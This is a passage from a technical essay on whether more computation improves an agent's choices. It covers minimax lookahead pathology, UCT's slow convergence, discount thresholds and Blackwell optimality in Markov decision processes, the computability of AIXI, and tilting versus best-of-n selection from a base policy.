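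Scores are usually carried back by minimax, which gives each position the value of the best move for the player whose turn it is, assuming the opponent also chooses the best move. Suppose every position offers two moves and there are no draws. A position is won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and lost if neither does. Suppose also that the winner at each position deep in the game is independent of the winner at its neighbors, and that at every level 61.8 percent of positions are wins for the player to move. Finally, suppose the program's evaluation function is wrong 1 percent of the time.

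A one-ply search recognizes a lost position only if it evaluates both resulting positions correctly, so its chance of error is about 2 percent. Most won positions have only one winning move, and the search misses the win if it misevaluates that move, so the chance of error in won positions is nearly 1 percent. Over all positions, the error rises from 1 percent to about 1.24 percent. Each further ply multiplies the error again, and a ten-ply search is wrong about 7.5 percent of the time, so the program would do better to use its evaluation function without searching.

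Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, bring together the explanations for why this rarely happens in real games. They find that the effect is strongest under three conditions:

- each position offers many moves;
- neighboring positions have unrelated values;
- the evaluation function can return only a few different scores, so it often fails to separate good moves from bad ones.

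Chess usually doesn't meet the second condition. A player who is a rook ahead will probably still be ahead after the next move, so a program that misjudges one line can find the right answer in others. Still, Nau and colleagues found cases of the effect in two chess endgames, in a modified version of the board game kalah, and in the 8-puzzle, where a player slides numbered tiles into order. *Thinking Too Much* describes the effect as a practical problem in pathfinding, where a program chooses a route across a map.

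### UCT and its guarantee

Many modern game programs use Monte Carlo tree search instead of plain minimax. The program builds a tree of positions one at a time, evaluates each new position and averages the results back along the path that led to it. The best-known version is UCT, short for upper confidence bounds applied to trees. At each position it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c √(log n / n<sub>a</sub>),

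where Q(a) is the average result of the move so far, n is the number of visits to the position and n<sub>a</sub> is the number of times the search has tried the move. The constant c sets how strongly the program favors moves it has tried less often.

Suppose that after 100 visits one move has an average of 0.6 from 90 tries and another has an average of 0.5 from 10. With c = 1 the scores are 0.83 and 1.18, so UCT picks the second move next. With c = 0.1 they are 0.62 and 0.57, so it picks the first.

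The bonus for a neglected move keeps growing as n grows, so UCT returns to every move infinitely often. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, who introduced UCT in 2006, proved that it identifies the best move in the limit, as *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) notes. This guarantees convergence in action when one move is strictly best, but it does not specify how long convergence takes.

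Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, show that a search can take extremely long to find the best policy. In a version of their example with 20 levels, the agent can leave at the first level and collect 0.95, or continue. The payment for leaving drops by 0.05 at each level until it reaches zero at the last, where continuing pays 1. The best policy is always to continue, but until the search has found the payment of 1, continuing from any level before the last looks at least 0.05 worse than leaving there.

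The exploration bonus has to make up for that difference. With their choice of c = √2, UCT must visit a position at least e<sup>m/800</sup> times to continue from it m times before finding the prize. So 40,000 visits at one level require about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> at the level above, and the same rule applies at the level above that. The time to find the prize grows super-exponentially with the number of levels, and with 20 levels no computer could run the search long enough.

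Coquelin and Munos blame excessive optimism. The average at a position includes all the poor choices the search made below it, so the average plus the bonus can be lower than the position's true value. They propose a larger bonus for positions with more levels below them. This protects against the worst case, but the program then divides its effort almost evenly between moves for a time that grows exponentially with depth, even when the right move is obvious.

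Hay and colleagues make the more basic criticism that UCT borrows its rule from the problem of a gambler choosing between slot machines. The gambler loses money on every trial of a bad machine, but simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so UCT is too biased against moves that currently look poor. The gambler's problem also has no point at which to stop and act. Hay and colleagues' alternatives, based on the value of computation, did better than the slot-machine rule on simple selection problems and in Go.

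More exploration can also cause problems. Nguyen and Ramanujan designed a family of artificial games, called critical win-loss games, in which UCT's decisions get worse as its budget grows. Every position in these games is a win for one side. If the player to move is losing, every move loses. If the player to move is winning, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with probability γ, the critical rate. No move is a mistake when γ = 0, and every winning position has exactly one winning move when γ = 1.

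Their main theorem, for games with γ = 1, is that UCT with a budget of N positions gets worse with more search if c is at least √(N³ / (2 log N)), even if its evaluation of every position is perfect. Such a large c makes the program explore the tree level by level. With two moves per position, the share of winning positions is 100% right after the winning move and 0% right after the losing move, so a program that relied only on its evaluations of these two positions would always choose correctly. The difference between the shares halves with each further ply, to 50 percentage points and then 25. UCT averages over all of these positions, and most of them are at the deepest level, where the two shares are almost equal.

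The theorem alone is weak evidence about real programs, because for N = 10,000 it requires a c of about 233,000, and c is normally close to 1. The experiments provide stronger evidence. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each combination of settings and gave UCT between 10 and 100,000 rounds of search. They replaced the perfect evaluations with scores drawn from the distribution of Stockfish 13's evaluations in real positions. With γ = 1, accuracy fell as the budget grew at every setting of c and every number of moves per position. With γ = 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves and c was high. With γ = 0.5, it almost never happened. Ordinary minimax search with standard shortcuts showed the same weakness when γ was 0.7 or more.

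Real chess can be as unforgiving as these games. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimate that 40 to 50 percent of the chess positions they sampled have a critical rate above 0.9. However, the evaluations of neighboring positions in their games are related only through who is winning, while a chess program's evaluations are related in many other ways. Nguyen and Ramanujan did not show that UCT plays real chess worse with more time, and Braun's ratings for a close relative of UCT rise at every step from no search to 100,000 searches.

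### Keeping the best answer so far

More search can't make the route planner's result worse because the planner measures each route exactly and keeps the shortest. A chess program has no such guarantee. If it kept the move with the highest score from any depth, that score might be a mistake that deeper search had corrected. Yang and colleagues' language models had the same problem when they had to evaluate their own programs without any further tests to run.

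An agent that can't measure how good its answers are can still expect more computation to help, if it draws the right conclusions from the results. In the framework of Hay and colleagues, ignoring the time it takes, a computation never lowers the expected value of the agent's choice, because the agent could always disregard the result. Minimax and UCT lack this guarantee because they don't weigh evidence by its reliability. In the two-move game above, minimax replaces a judgment that is right 99 percent of the time with a combination of many judgments that is right less often. A program given its own error rates could combine all the judgments and search deeper without making its choices worse on average.

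Even then the promise is only about averages. Sandmann and colleagues looked inside Leela's neural network, which has 15 layers, and read off the move it would choose after each one. In a tournament between these partial networks, the rating rose from 351 for the input alone to 2,268 for the full network. But the researchers also collected 8,648 puzzles where an intermediate layer had the right move and the final output did not. The network had usually replaced a sacrifice or another forcing move with a quiet one. When the researchers weakened its late preference for safe play, it solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles. The preference probably helps in most games, and the extra layers improve the network overall while making it worse in these positions. (The layers are fixed computation and not a budget that a user can set, so this is an analogy to longer search rather than a case of it.)

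Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend that anyone using UCT first plot its performance against its budget in the intended task. Such a plot would reveal the decline in their own games, but it would not help with the tree that Coquelin and Munos built. UCT would soon spend almost all its visits there on the payment of 0.95, and the plot would stay flat for any feasible budget. Both the score and the choice would appear to have converged, even though UCT had not yet found the better option. A guarantee of convergence in the limit provides no way to recognize when the limit is near.

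## When a finite budget is enough, and when no one can tell

UCT is guaranteed to find the best move eventually, but not by any particular time. For some other problems, an agent can calculate how far ahead it needs to look. The best understood of these are finite Markov decision processes, which have finitely many states and actions, and in which the current state and action determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state. A warehouse robot faces such a problem if its rewards and movements depend only on which aisle it is in, what it is carrying and which action it takes.

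### Seven steps or eight

Suppose an agent can either stay where it is and earn 1 per step (option A), or leave, earn nothing for 5 steps, and then earn 3 per step (option B). Over a horizon of T steps, A earns T and B earns 3(T − 5), provided T is at least 5. A is ahead by 7 to 6 after seven steps, but B is ahead by 9 to 8 after eight, and its lead grows by 2 with each further step.

An agent that always plans seven steps ahead therefore stays forever, while one that plans eight steps ahead leaves at once. Planning more than eight steps ahead leads to the same behavior as planning eight.

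An agent with a fixed deadline can cross the threshold in the other direction. With 20 steps left it should leave, but if it is delayed until only 7 remain, it should stay. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains that the best action before a deadline generally depends on how many steps are left. With no deadline and discounted rewards, at least one best policy depends only on the state.

Discounting means multiplying a reward by a factor β, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. A is then worth 1/(1 − β) and B is worth 3β<sup>5</sup>/(1 − β), so B is better when β is above (1/3)<sup>1/5</sup>, or about 0.803. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) derives the same formula for any "distracting" problem, where a small reward is close by and a larger one is D steps away. The threshold is the ratio of the small reward to the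 large one, raised to the power 1/D. No discount factor is high enough for every such problem. At β = 0.99, the agent would still choose A if B's rewards took 110 steps to start.

Strictly speaking, changing the discount factor β changes the goal, because it changes how much the agent values later rewards. But the discount factor works as a budget when the agent cares about the long run and discounts only to keep the computation manageable. The upper bounds on running time for standard methods grow with 1/(1 − β), so a more farsighted calculation takes longer.

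### Blackwell optimality

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor above some value less than 1. Leaving for B is Blackwell optimal in the example. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every finite Markov decision process has a threshold discount factor above which any policy that is optimal for the discounted problem is also Blackwell optimal. An agent that knows this threshold can find a Blackwell optimal policy by solving a single discounted problem with a discount factor above it.

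*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) explains why such thresholds exist. If a policy depends only on the state, its value is a ratio of two polynomials in β, and two different ratios of this kind can cross only finitely many times. There are also only finitely many such policies that don't choose at random, so their order stops changing after the last crossing. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) points out that this divides the discount factors from 0 up to 1 into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy. The example has two segments, one for A and one for B, but a larger problem may have many.

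The last switch can come extremely late. Allamigeon and colleagues construct a family of problems that shows this. In a version with 21 states, the agent can wait and earn nothing, or pay 3 to begin a run of 20 coin flips. If every flip lands heads, it earns 1 per step forever, but the first tails sends it back to the start. It succeeds about once in a million attempts, so it should play only if it values a permanent income of 1 per step at more than about 3.1 million. That requires a discount factor above roughly 0.9999997, and each extra flip doubles the required value. An agent with any ordinary discount factor would wait forever, and no one could tell from its behavior that a more farsighted agent would gamble.

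The threshold is much lower if nothing happens by chance and the agent cares only about its average reward per step. Allamigeon and colleagues cite an older result that, in that case, 1/(1 − β) never needs to exceed 8Wn<sup>3</sup>, where n is the number of states and W is the largest reward. For A and B this bound is about 5,000, but the true figure is about 5, so even a good general bound can greatly overstate the budget a particular problem needs.

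Setting β as close to 1 as possible is risky. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that a computer with finite precision may then effectively maximize only the long-run average and miss differences between policies with the same average. The paper recommends a factor above the threshold but not too close to 1, which requires some idea of where the threshold is. Allamigeon and colleagues' bounds use the number of states, the size of the rewards and the common denominator of the probabilities. No general bound is possible without restrictions of this kind on the numbers.

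### The choice settles before the values

Value iteration is a standard way to solve these problems. It computes the best achievable value from every state with one step to go, then two, then three, building each round on the one before. In the example with β = 0.9, staying has a slightly higher estimated value than leaving in round 9, 6.13 to 6.09. Leaving moves ahead in round 10, 7.25 to 6.51, and stays ahead in every later round. The agent's choice therefore stops changing when its estimate of the value of leaving is only 41 percent of the final value, 17.71. The estimate takes 49 rounds to come within 1 percent of that value.

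How soon the choice settles depends on the action gap, which is what the agent loses by taking the second-best action once and acting optimally afterward. Staying for one step and then leaving is worth 1 + 0.9 × 17.71 = 16.94, so the gap is 0.77. In this problem the gap is 3β<sup>5</sup> − 1 whenever B is better, and it shrinks to zero as β falls toward the threshold.

| Discount factor | Action gap | First round from which B always leads |
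|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.85 | 8 |
| 0.90 | 0.77 | 10 |
| 0.81 | 0.046 | 18 |
| 0.803 | 0.0016 | 33 |

The choice takes longest to settle when a wrong choice loses the least. At β = 0.803, for example, an agent that stays forever loses less than 0.01 in total.

By Shapiro's turnpike theorem, every finite discounted problem has a number K such that, whenever more than K steps remain, the best action is also a best action for the infinite horizon. *Turnpikes and Random Walk* (Piunovskiy, 2021) gives a short proof using the action gap. Once every estimated value is within half the gap of its final value, an inferior action cannot look best, because the overestimate of its value and the underestimate of the best action's value would have to add up to more than the gap.

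The agent can turn this argument into a test. No reward in the example exceeds 3, so after k rounds no value can be off by more than 30 × 0.9<sup>k</sup>. In round 42, leaving is ahead by 0.77, and the errors in the two options can add up to at most 0.72. The agent then has proof that its choice is final, although it had been final since round 10. The test is slow because it allows for errors in opposite directions. Here value iteration underestimates every state by the same amount, which doesn't affect the comparison. If the gap were ten times smaller, the test would need about 22 more rounds.

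When two options are exactly tied, an agent's choice may never settle, however far ahead it looks. Take a discount factor of 1/2 and two new options. C gives rewards of 1, 0, 3, 0, 3 and so on, while D gives 0, 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on. Both are worth exactly 2. An agent that looks one step ahead chooses C, one that looks two steps ahead chooses D, and the choice keeps alternating as the horizon grows. The gap between their totals halves with each added step, so the choice matters less and less. This is consistent with the turnpike theorem, which guarantees only that the agent eventually chooses among the best actions. If every state has a single best action, the agent's actions converge as well as its values.

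Without discounting, the values can grow forever, so the proof fails. Piunovskiy proves a version of the theorem for the case where the benefit of one more step becomes the same from every state. Problems that run in cycles can violate this condition. If a two-state cycle gives a reward of 2 on every second step, then however many steps remain, one more step adds 2 from one state and nothing from the other.

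Even when a sufficient horizon exists, it may be too long to use. In *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) note that a program can compute a horizon long enough to reveal the best infinite-horizon action, but that this horizon can be exponentially large in the size of the problem's description. They also prove that finding the best first action for a given deadline is EXPTIME-complete when the deadline is written in binary, so every general method must take exponential time on some problems. Yet methods based on linear programming find the best infinite-horizon policy in polynomial time, so a problem that requires an enormous horizon under one method can still be solved efficiently by another.

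### Agents that don't know their world

All of this assumes the agent knows which problem it faces. An agent in an unfamiliar world also has to learn how the world works, and the most general theory of how it might do so begins with prediction.

Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 that a predictor should consider every program that could have produced what it has seen so far, and give shorter programs more weight. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, sets out the formula for a string of bits x:

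M(x) = Σ 2<sup>−|p|</sup>,

where the sum runs over the shortest inputs p that make a universal computer print something beginning with x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. If a 10-bit program prints zeros forever, it contributes 1/1,024 to the weight of a string of zeros. A 30-bit program that prints the same zeros and later switches to ones contributes about a billionth. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

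If some computable process generates the data, these predictions converge to the true probabilities. The method is attractive as an ideal because this convergence requires no other assumption about where the data come from.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, adds actions and rewards. It considers every environment that a program can describe in a suitable sense, weights each one in a similar way and updates the weights as evidence arrives. At every step it takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward over the whole future. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program can do this exactly. If one could, a computable environment could run a copy of that program. The environment would give no reward as long as the agent did what the copy did, and a reward of 1 per step forever once the agent did anything else. AIXI would learn that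 its current behavior brought no reward, and the expected reward from deviating would eventually exceed the expected reward from continuing. It would then deviate from its own program, which is a contradiction.

### Approaching an answer without knowing how close it is

A program can sometimes approximate a quantity that no program can compute exactly. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) separates two cases. A program can approximate an estimable quantity to any precision chosen in advance. It can also approximate a limit-computable quantity to arbitrary precision, but we don't know what precision it has reached.

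The standard example is deciding whether a given program ever stops. One can run the program and answer "no" until it stops, then switch to "yes". This method changes its answer at most once and is always right in the end. But while the answer is "no", nobody using this method can tell whether that is final.

Solomonoff's predictions have the same difficulty, but worse. Someone could approximate M(x) by running all programs in parallel and adding the weight of each one that prints x. This total never falls, but a prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so it can rise or fall. Suppose the programs found so far give 0.015 for M(x1) and 0.020 for M(x), so the predicted probability that 1 comes next is 75 percent. If a 7-bit program then prints x followed by a 0, it adds 1/128 to M(x) alone, and the prediction drops to 54 percent. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, emphasizes that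 each further stage of computation approximates M at least as accurately as the last, but that this is not guaranteed for the predictions.

Leike and Hutter call a program that approaches a limit-computable answer an anytime algorithm. Its answer is close to correct once it has run long enough, but nobody knows how long is enough. They argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, because otherwise it could not guide practical research.

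### Two obstacles for AIXI

By this standard AIXI fails as originally defined. Leike and Hutter give two reasons.

The first is ties. A program can approximate the value of each action, but if two actions have exactly the same value, which estimate is higher can keep changing, as it did for C and D. Either action will do, but it is hard to find out that they are tied, because a tie and a tiny difference look the same at every finite stage.

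The second reason is how Hutter defined value over an infinite future. Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing output, and these can be thought of as worlds that end. Hutter's iterative value function counts only rewards in futures that continue forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and the world continues forever with no further reward. An agent using the iterative definition chooses the second action. To approximate this value, a program would have to establish that a world continues forever, which no finite run can do.

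A recursive value function adds the current reward to the expected value of what follows, so rewards count even if the world later ends. An agent using it takes the reward of 1. This definition is also easier to approximate. If rewards are never negative, the program can add each one to a running total as soon as it is computed, and the total never falls. The value is then a ratio of two rising quantities, like Solomonoff's predictions, and is limit computable.

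The remaining problem is ties, which an agent can avoid by accepting any action whose value is within some small ε of the best. One simple rule is to keep the current choice until another looks better by more than ε. With C and D and an ε of 0.1, the agent would switch for the last time at a horizon of four steps, where D leads by 0.125, and then keep D. Leike and Hutter use a different construction to prove that, with the recursive definition, some ε-optimal version of AIXI is limit computable. They can also let ε shrink toward zero over the agent's life at any computable rate, so the agent loses little value by accepting near-best actions.

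The main entries in the results table use levels of computability. Δ₁ means computable, and Δ₂ means limit computable. Δ₃ means limit computable by a hypothetical machine that can look up whether any given program stops, and Δ₄ is one level higher.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its world, which is computable and never ends | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime | Δ₃ | Δ₂, not Δ₁ |
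| AIXI with an infinite horizon, iterative value | Δ₄, not Δ₂ | Δ₃, not Δ₂ |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, recursive value | Δ₃ | Δ₂, not Δ₁ |

The levels are upper limits on the difficulty. The entries with "not" are lower limits, which Leike and Hutter prove for particular choices of universal computer. (The result that exact AIXI is not computable holds for every choice.)

The first row is the closest to a finite Markov decision process. Discounting lets the agent ignore everything beyond some horizon. With β = 0.9, rewards more than 44 steps away make up less than 1 percent of the possible total. The agent can therefore compute an action and know that it is nearly optimal. Exact optimality is harder even here, because actions can tie in value.

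The third row contains the proof that AIXI is not limit computable. Allowing an error of ε does not help there, so the obstacle is the requirement to survive forever, not the ties. The table does not settle whether exactly optimal behavior is limit computable for the recursive version in the last row. Leike and Hutter show that ties can make exact optimality unattainable for an agent that knows its world, if a program can only approximate that world from below. Their proof assumes a fixed rule for choosing between tied actions.

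In his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) favors the recursive definition because it correctly maximizes expected reward and is easier to compute. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) question whether the missing probability should count as a chance of death. It might instead represent ignorance about what comes next, since a program that stops making predictions need not describe a world that stops. They recover the recursive value function under this reading too. Whether a larger budget brings an agent close to its ideal policy can therefore depend on details of the goal that nobody would notice in the agent's everyday behavior.

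### Final, with no way to know

For any history, the program for the limit-computable version of AIXI revises its choice of action finitely many times and then never changes it again. But for the universal computers in Leike and Hutter's hardness proof, no computable test can always recognize when the program has made its last revision. With such a test, one could run the program until the test succeeded and then read off the action. That would make the ε-optimal agent computable, which contradicts the table.

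The same argument rules out a computable upper limit on the budget required. If someone could calculate that a trillion steps were enough for a given history, running the program for that long would compute the answer. A test can still succeed in particular cases, as the one in round 42 did for A and B, but no test can cover every history an agent might meet.

Leike and Hutter observe that there are only finitely many different policies over a fixed number of steps, so some program must contain the right one as a lookup table. The ideal policy for any given finite lifetime is computable in this sense, but no general procedure can produce the right table from the lifetime. This is the designer's problem from bounded optimality in its most extreme form.

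### Is it a useful ideal?

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) defends AIXI as an upper bound, as measured by the Legg-Hutter score. This score averages an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. By definition, no agent scores higher than AIXI. The paper acknowledges that neither AIXI nor the score is computable. It cites algorithms that are still impractical as evidence that the right algorithms could, in principle, raise the score with more computation and data.

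Sterkenburg doubts that approximating the ideal means much, because any computable method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction under some choice of universal computer and limit on its running time. Hilary Putnam also showed in 1963 that no computable approximation keeps the property that made the ideal attractive, the ability to learn every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, one can build a computable sequence that the predictor never learns by always choosing a next bit that it considers no more likely than the alternative. For example, a predictor that always gives 0 and 1 equal chances never learns a string of zeros.

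Neth adds that different approximations may not agree in the long run. Solomonoff's predictions depend on the choice of universal computer, and defenders reply that the differences almost surely disappear as evidence accumulates. That holds for the uncomputable ideals, but two computable approximations can rule out different sequences from the start, and more shared evidence may then push them toward complete disagreement. Neth also argues that a physical agent can probably act only on beliefs it can compute, in answer to the objection that an agent might hold the ideal beliefs and use the approximation only to calculate. This seems right for predicting what the agent will do.

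The ceiling has a similar weakness. Leike's thesis shows that an unlucky choice of universal computer can make AIXI behave very badly, and concludes that the Legg-Hutter score is entirely subjective. AIXI is still a precise definition of ideal goal pursuit for an agent that knows almost nothing in advance, and it is useful for proving what no program can do, but it is a poor basis for forecasting how a particular agent will change with a larger budget. Limit computability guarantees that some program eventually reaches the ceiling, but it puts no bound on how long that takes, and the agent in question may be running a different program. The forecast for A and B was possible because the rewards, the delay and the discount factor were known. For real learning methods, Sterkenburg advises studying the assumptions built into each one. When the world is unknown, those assumptions are also the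 best available evidence of what more computation will do.

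## Selecting from a base distribution

AIXI weighs every program that could describe its world. Most agents start from something narrower, such as a habit or a trained model, which produces some options far more often than others. This starting point is the base policy, and an agent can use its budget to choose among the options the base policy produces. We assume for now that the agent chooses by a score that exactly matches its goal, since a flawed score causes separate problems.

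### Tilting the base policy

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, model a limited agent by multiplying each option's base probability by a factor that grows with its utility, the number that the goal assigns to it. The new probability of option x is

p(x) = p₀(x) e<sup>βU(x)</sup> / Z,

where p₀(x) is the base probability, U(x) is the utility and Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how strongly utility counts. In physics the same formula describes molecules at a given temperature, with β as the reciprocal of the temperature, so a colder agent is a more selective one. Another name for the operation is tilting.

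Suppose that out of habit a diner orders soup on 90 percent of visits, curry on 9 percent and fish on 1 percent. She values soup at 0, curry at 0.5 and fish at 1.

| β | Soup | Curry | Fish | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 5 | 25.9% | 31.5% | 42.6% | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 5.7% | 93.9% | 0.97 |

At β = 0 she follows her habit, and as β goes to infinity the probability that she orders fish approaches 1. If two dishes tied for best, their probabilities would keep the ratio they had in the base policy, however large β became.

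An option's probability rises with β as long as its utility is above the current average. The probability that she orders curry therefore rises until β is about 4.5, where it reaches 32 percent, and then falls as fish becomes more likely. Someone who saw only the early part of this process might expect her to settle on curry.

Average utility never falls as β rises, so tilting converges in value. If one option is strictly best, tilting also converges in action, but slowly when the second-best option is almost as good. With two options worth 1.000 and 0.999 that are equally likely under the base distribution, the agent needs a β of about 4,600 to pick the better one 99 percent of the time.

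### What β costs

Among all possible policies, the tilted one maximizes

expected utility − (1/β) × KL divergence from the base policy.

So 1/β is the price, in utility, of moving one nat away from the base policy. Many methods for training language models by reward aim at the same objective, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, point out. (In that field β usually stands for the price itself, the reciprocal of the β used here.)

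Ortega and Braun derive this cost from assumptions about narrowing down a set of possibilities. The cost depends only on the probability of the set that remains, it rises as that probability falls, and the costs of successive steps add up. Only a logarithm fits these assumptions, so narrowing the possibilities to a set with probability 1/8 has three times the cost of narrowing them to a set with probability 1/2.

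*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes how to carry out the tilting by drawing samples. The agent draws an option from the base policy and accepts it with probability e<sup>β(U(x) − U*)</sup>, where U* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the option, it draws again. With β = 5, the diner accepts fish whenever it comes up, curry 8 percent of the time and soup 0.7 percent of the time, and she needs 43 draws on average. With β = 10, she needs 94. The average never exceeds 100, however large β is, because fish comes up once in a hundred draws.

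The diner can achieve ideal behavior in so few draws only if she knows that nothing on the menu is worth more than 1. If she wrongly thinks a dish worth 1.5 might exist and sets U* accordingly, she rejects even fish nearly every time. At β = 10, her average rises from 94 draws to about 14,000, while her probability of choosing each dish stays the same.

The number of options doesn't affect the number of draws needed, as long as the share of good ones stays the same. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among a million options with utilities between 0 and 1. With the distribution they used, β = 50 requires about 99 draws and gives an average utility of 0.98, compared with 0.33 for a random choice. Halving the remaining gap to 1 roughly doubles the number of draws.

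This theory's weak point is its link between divergence and effort. Ortega and colleagues treat the effort of a search as proportional to the logarithm of the expected number of draws, but if each draw takes a minute, the time spent is proportional to the number itself. *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making* (Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues, 2015) gives a more careful relation, in which e<sup>KL</sup> is a lower limit on the average number of draws. For the diner with β = 5, this limit is about 5, far below the 43 draws she makes, so KL divergence is a poor measure of how long her behavior took to change, though it is a good measure of how much it changed.

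An agent that chose its own trade-off between utility and effort would have to decide how much to think, then how much to think about that decision, and so on. Ortega and colleagues avoid this regress by assuming that the agent pursues utility until something interrupts it, though to an outside observer its behavior looks like a deliberate compromise. On this view, β summarizes what the agent did with its budget, so predicting behavior under a larger budget requires a separate account of how β grows with the budget.

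### Keeping the best of n

Best-of-n has an obvious budget, the number of draws. Beirami and colleagues give the distribution it produces when no two outputs have the same score. The probability of ending up with output y is

F(y)<sup>n</sup> − F⁻(y)<sup>n</sup>,

where F(y) is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The first term is the chance that all n draws score no higher than y, and the second removes the cases where all of them score lower. If the diner imagines ten meals from her habit and keeps the best, she orders soup with probability 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35 percent. She orders curry with probability 0.99<sup>10</sup> − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 56 percent, and fish the remaining 10 percent of the time.

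Researchers often describe best-of-n by its KL divergence from the base policy, using the formula

log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula for the KL divergence follows from ranking all possible outputs by score, so that a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 (the worst) and 1 (the best). The best of n draws lands below u with probability u<sup>n</sup>, so its density at u is n u<sup>n−1</sup>. The base density is 1 everywhere, so the KL divergence is the average of log(n u<sup>n−1</sup>) over the distribution of the best draw, which is log n − (n−1)/n. This gives 1.4 nats for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Each further tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 nats.

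Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is an upper bound, though several papers, including *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated it as exact. The derivation gives every draw its own rank, but an output that can come up twice occupies a range of ranks. Merging those ranks can reduce the divergence but never increase it.

A simple example is a fair coin where heads scores 1 and tails scores 0. The best of n tosses is tails with probability 1/2<sup>n</sup>, so as n grows the policy quickly approaches "always heads", whose KL divergence from the base is log 2, or 0.69 nats. The standard formula for that divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives 3.6 nats at n = 100 and grows without bound as n increases.

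The formula is accurate when repeats are unlikely. If no output has a base probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For paragraphs of text, where δ might be one in a billion, the error at n = 100 is at most 0.00002 nats. For yes-or-no answers, the formula is useless when n is large.

In this example, best-of-n gives the diner a higher average utility than tilting for the same number of draws, but tilting always gives the highest average utility for a given divergence. Tilting with β = 5 takes 43 draws on average and gives her an average utility of 0.58, while the best of 43 draws gives her 0.67. But best-of-43 moves her 2.45 nats from her habit, and tilting by the same 2.45 nats would give her 0.73.

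### When the two methods agree

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while tilting also uses their sizes. If fish were worth 2 to the diner instead of 1, she would order it just as often under best-of-n. Under tilting with β = 5, she would order it 99 percent of the time instead of 43 percent.

The two methods can still produce the same distribution. Best-of-n multiplies the base density of each output by n F<sup>n−1</sup>, and tilting multiplies it by e<sup>βU</sup>/Z. These factors match when log F rises linearly with utility up to some maximum, which means that scores under the base policy become exponentially rarer the further they fall below that maximum. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that for a single output this is the only case of exact equality. In this case β is proportional to n − 1, so when n is large,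 doubling it has about the same effect as doubling β.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar's main result is that the two methods converge on long outputs under much broader conditions, in the sense that the KL divergence between the two policies, divided by the number of tokens m, goes to zero as m grows. Earlier work had proved this for tokens drawn independently. They prove it for texts in which each token depends on the one before and the reward is a sum over neighboring tokens. The result holds because a long text's average reward per token is nearly always close to its typical value, and the chance of a higher average s falls off like e<sup>−mJ(s)</sup> for some function J. The best of e<sup>mδ</sup> draws therefore has an average reward close to the s at which J(s) = δ, and tilting by a total of mδ nats leads to the same average.

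This equivalence requires an enormous number of draws. If δ is 0.1 nats per token, a text of 100 tokens requires about 22,000 draws and a text of 200 tokens requires about 485 million. With only a hundred draws of a long text, δ is tiny, so neither method can change the text much. The difference per token can also approach zero while the total difference keeps growing, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that both methods choose a particular strategy equally often.

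### A rare strategy

Suppose the base policy produces the best available strategy once in 10,000 draws. Best-of-n selects it whenever it appears among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9999<sup>n</sup>.

| Draws | Chance of choosing the rare strategy |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| about 1,050 | 10% |
| about 6,900 | 50% |
| about 23,000 | 90% |

If a strategy has a base probability of one in 10,000, the chance of drawing it at least once is about 0.1, 1, 10, 63 and almost 100 percent for budgets of 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 draws. The rise looks sudden on a logarithmic axis, but on a linear axis the curve is steepest at the first draw, which adds 0.01 percentage points, and every later draw adds slightly less. Going from 10 to 90 percent takes about 22 times as many draws, whether the base probability is one in 10,000 or one in a billion.

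If the rare strategy is unlike the common ones, selecting it produces a different kind of output, even though the procedure is the same at every n. But there is no budget at which limited pursuit of the goal becomes ideal pursuit, because the chance of missing the strategy shrinks steadily as n grows and never reaches zero.

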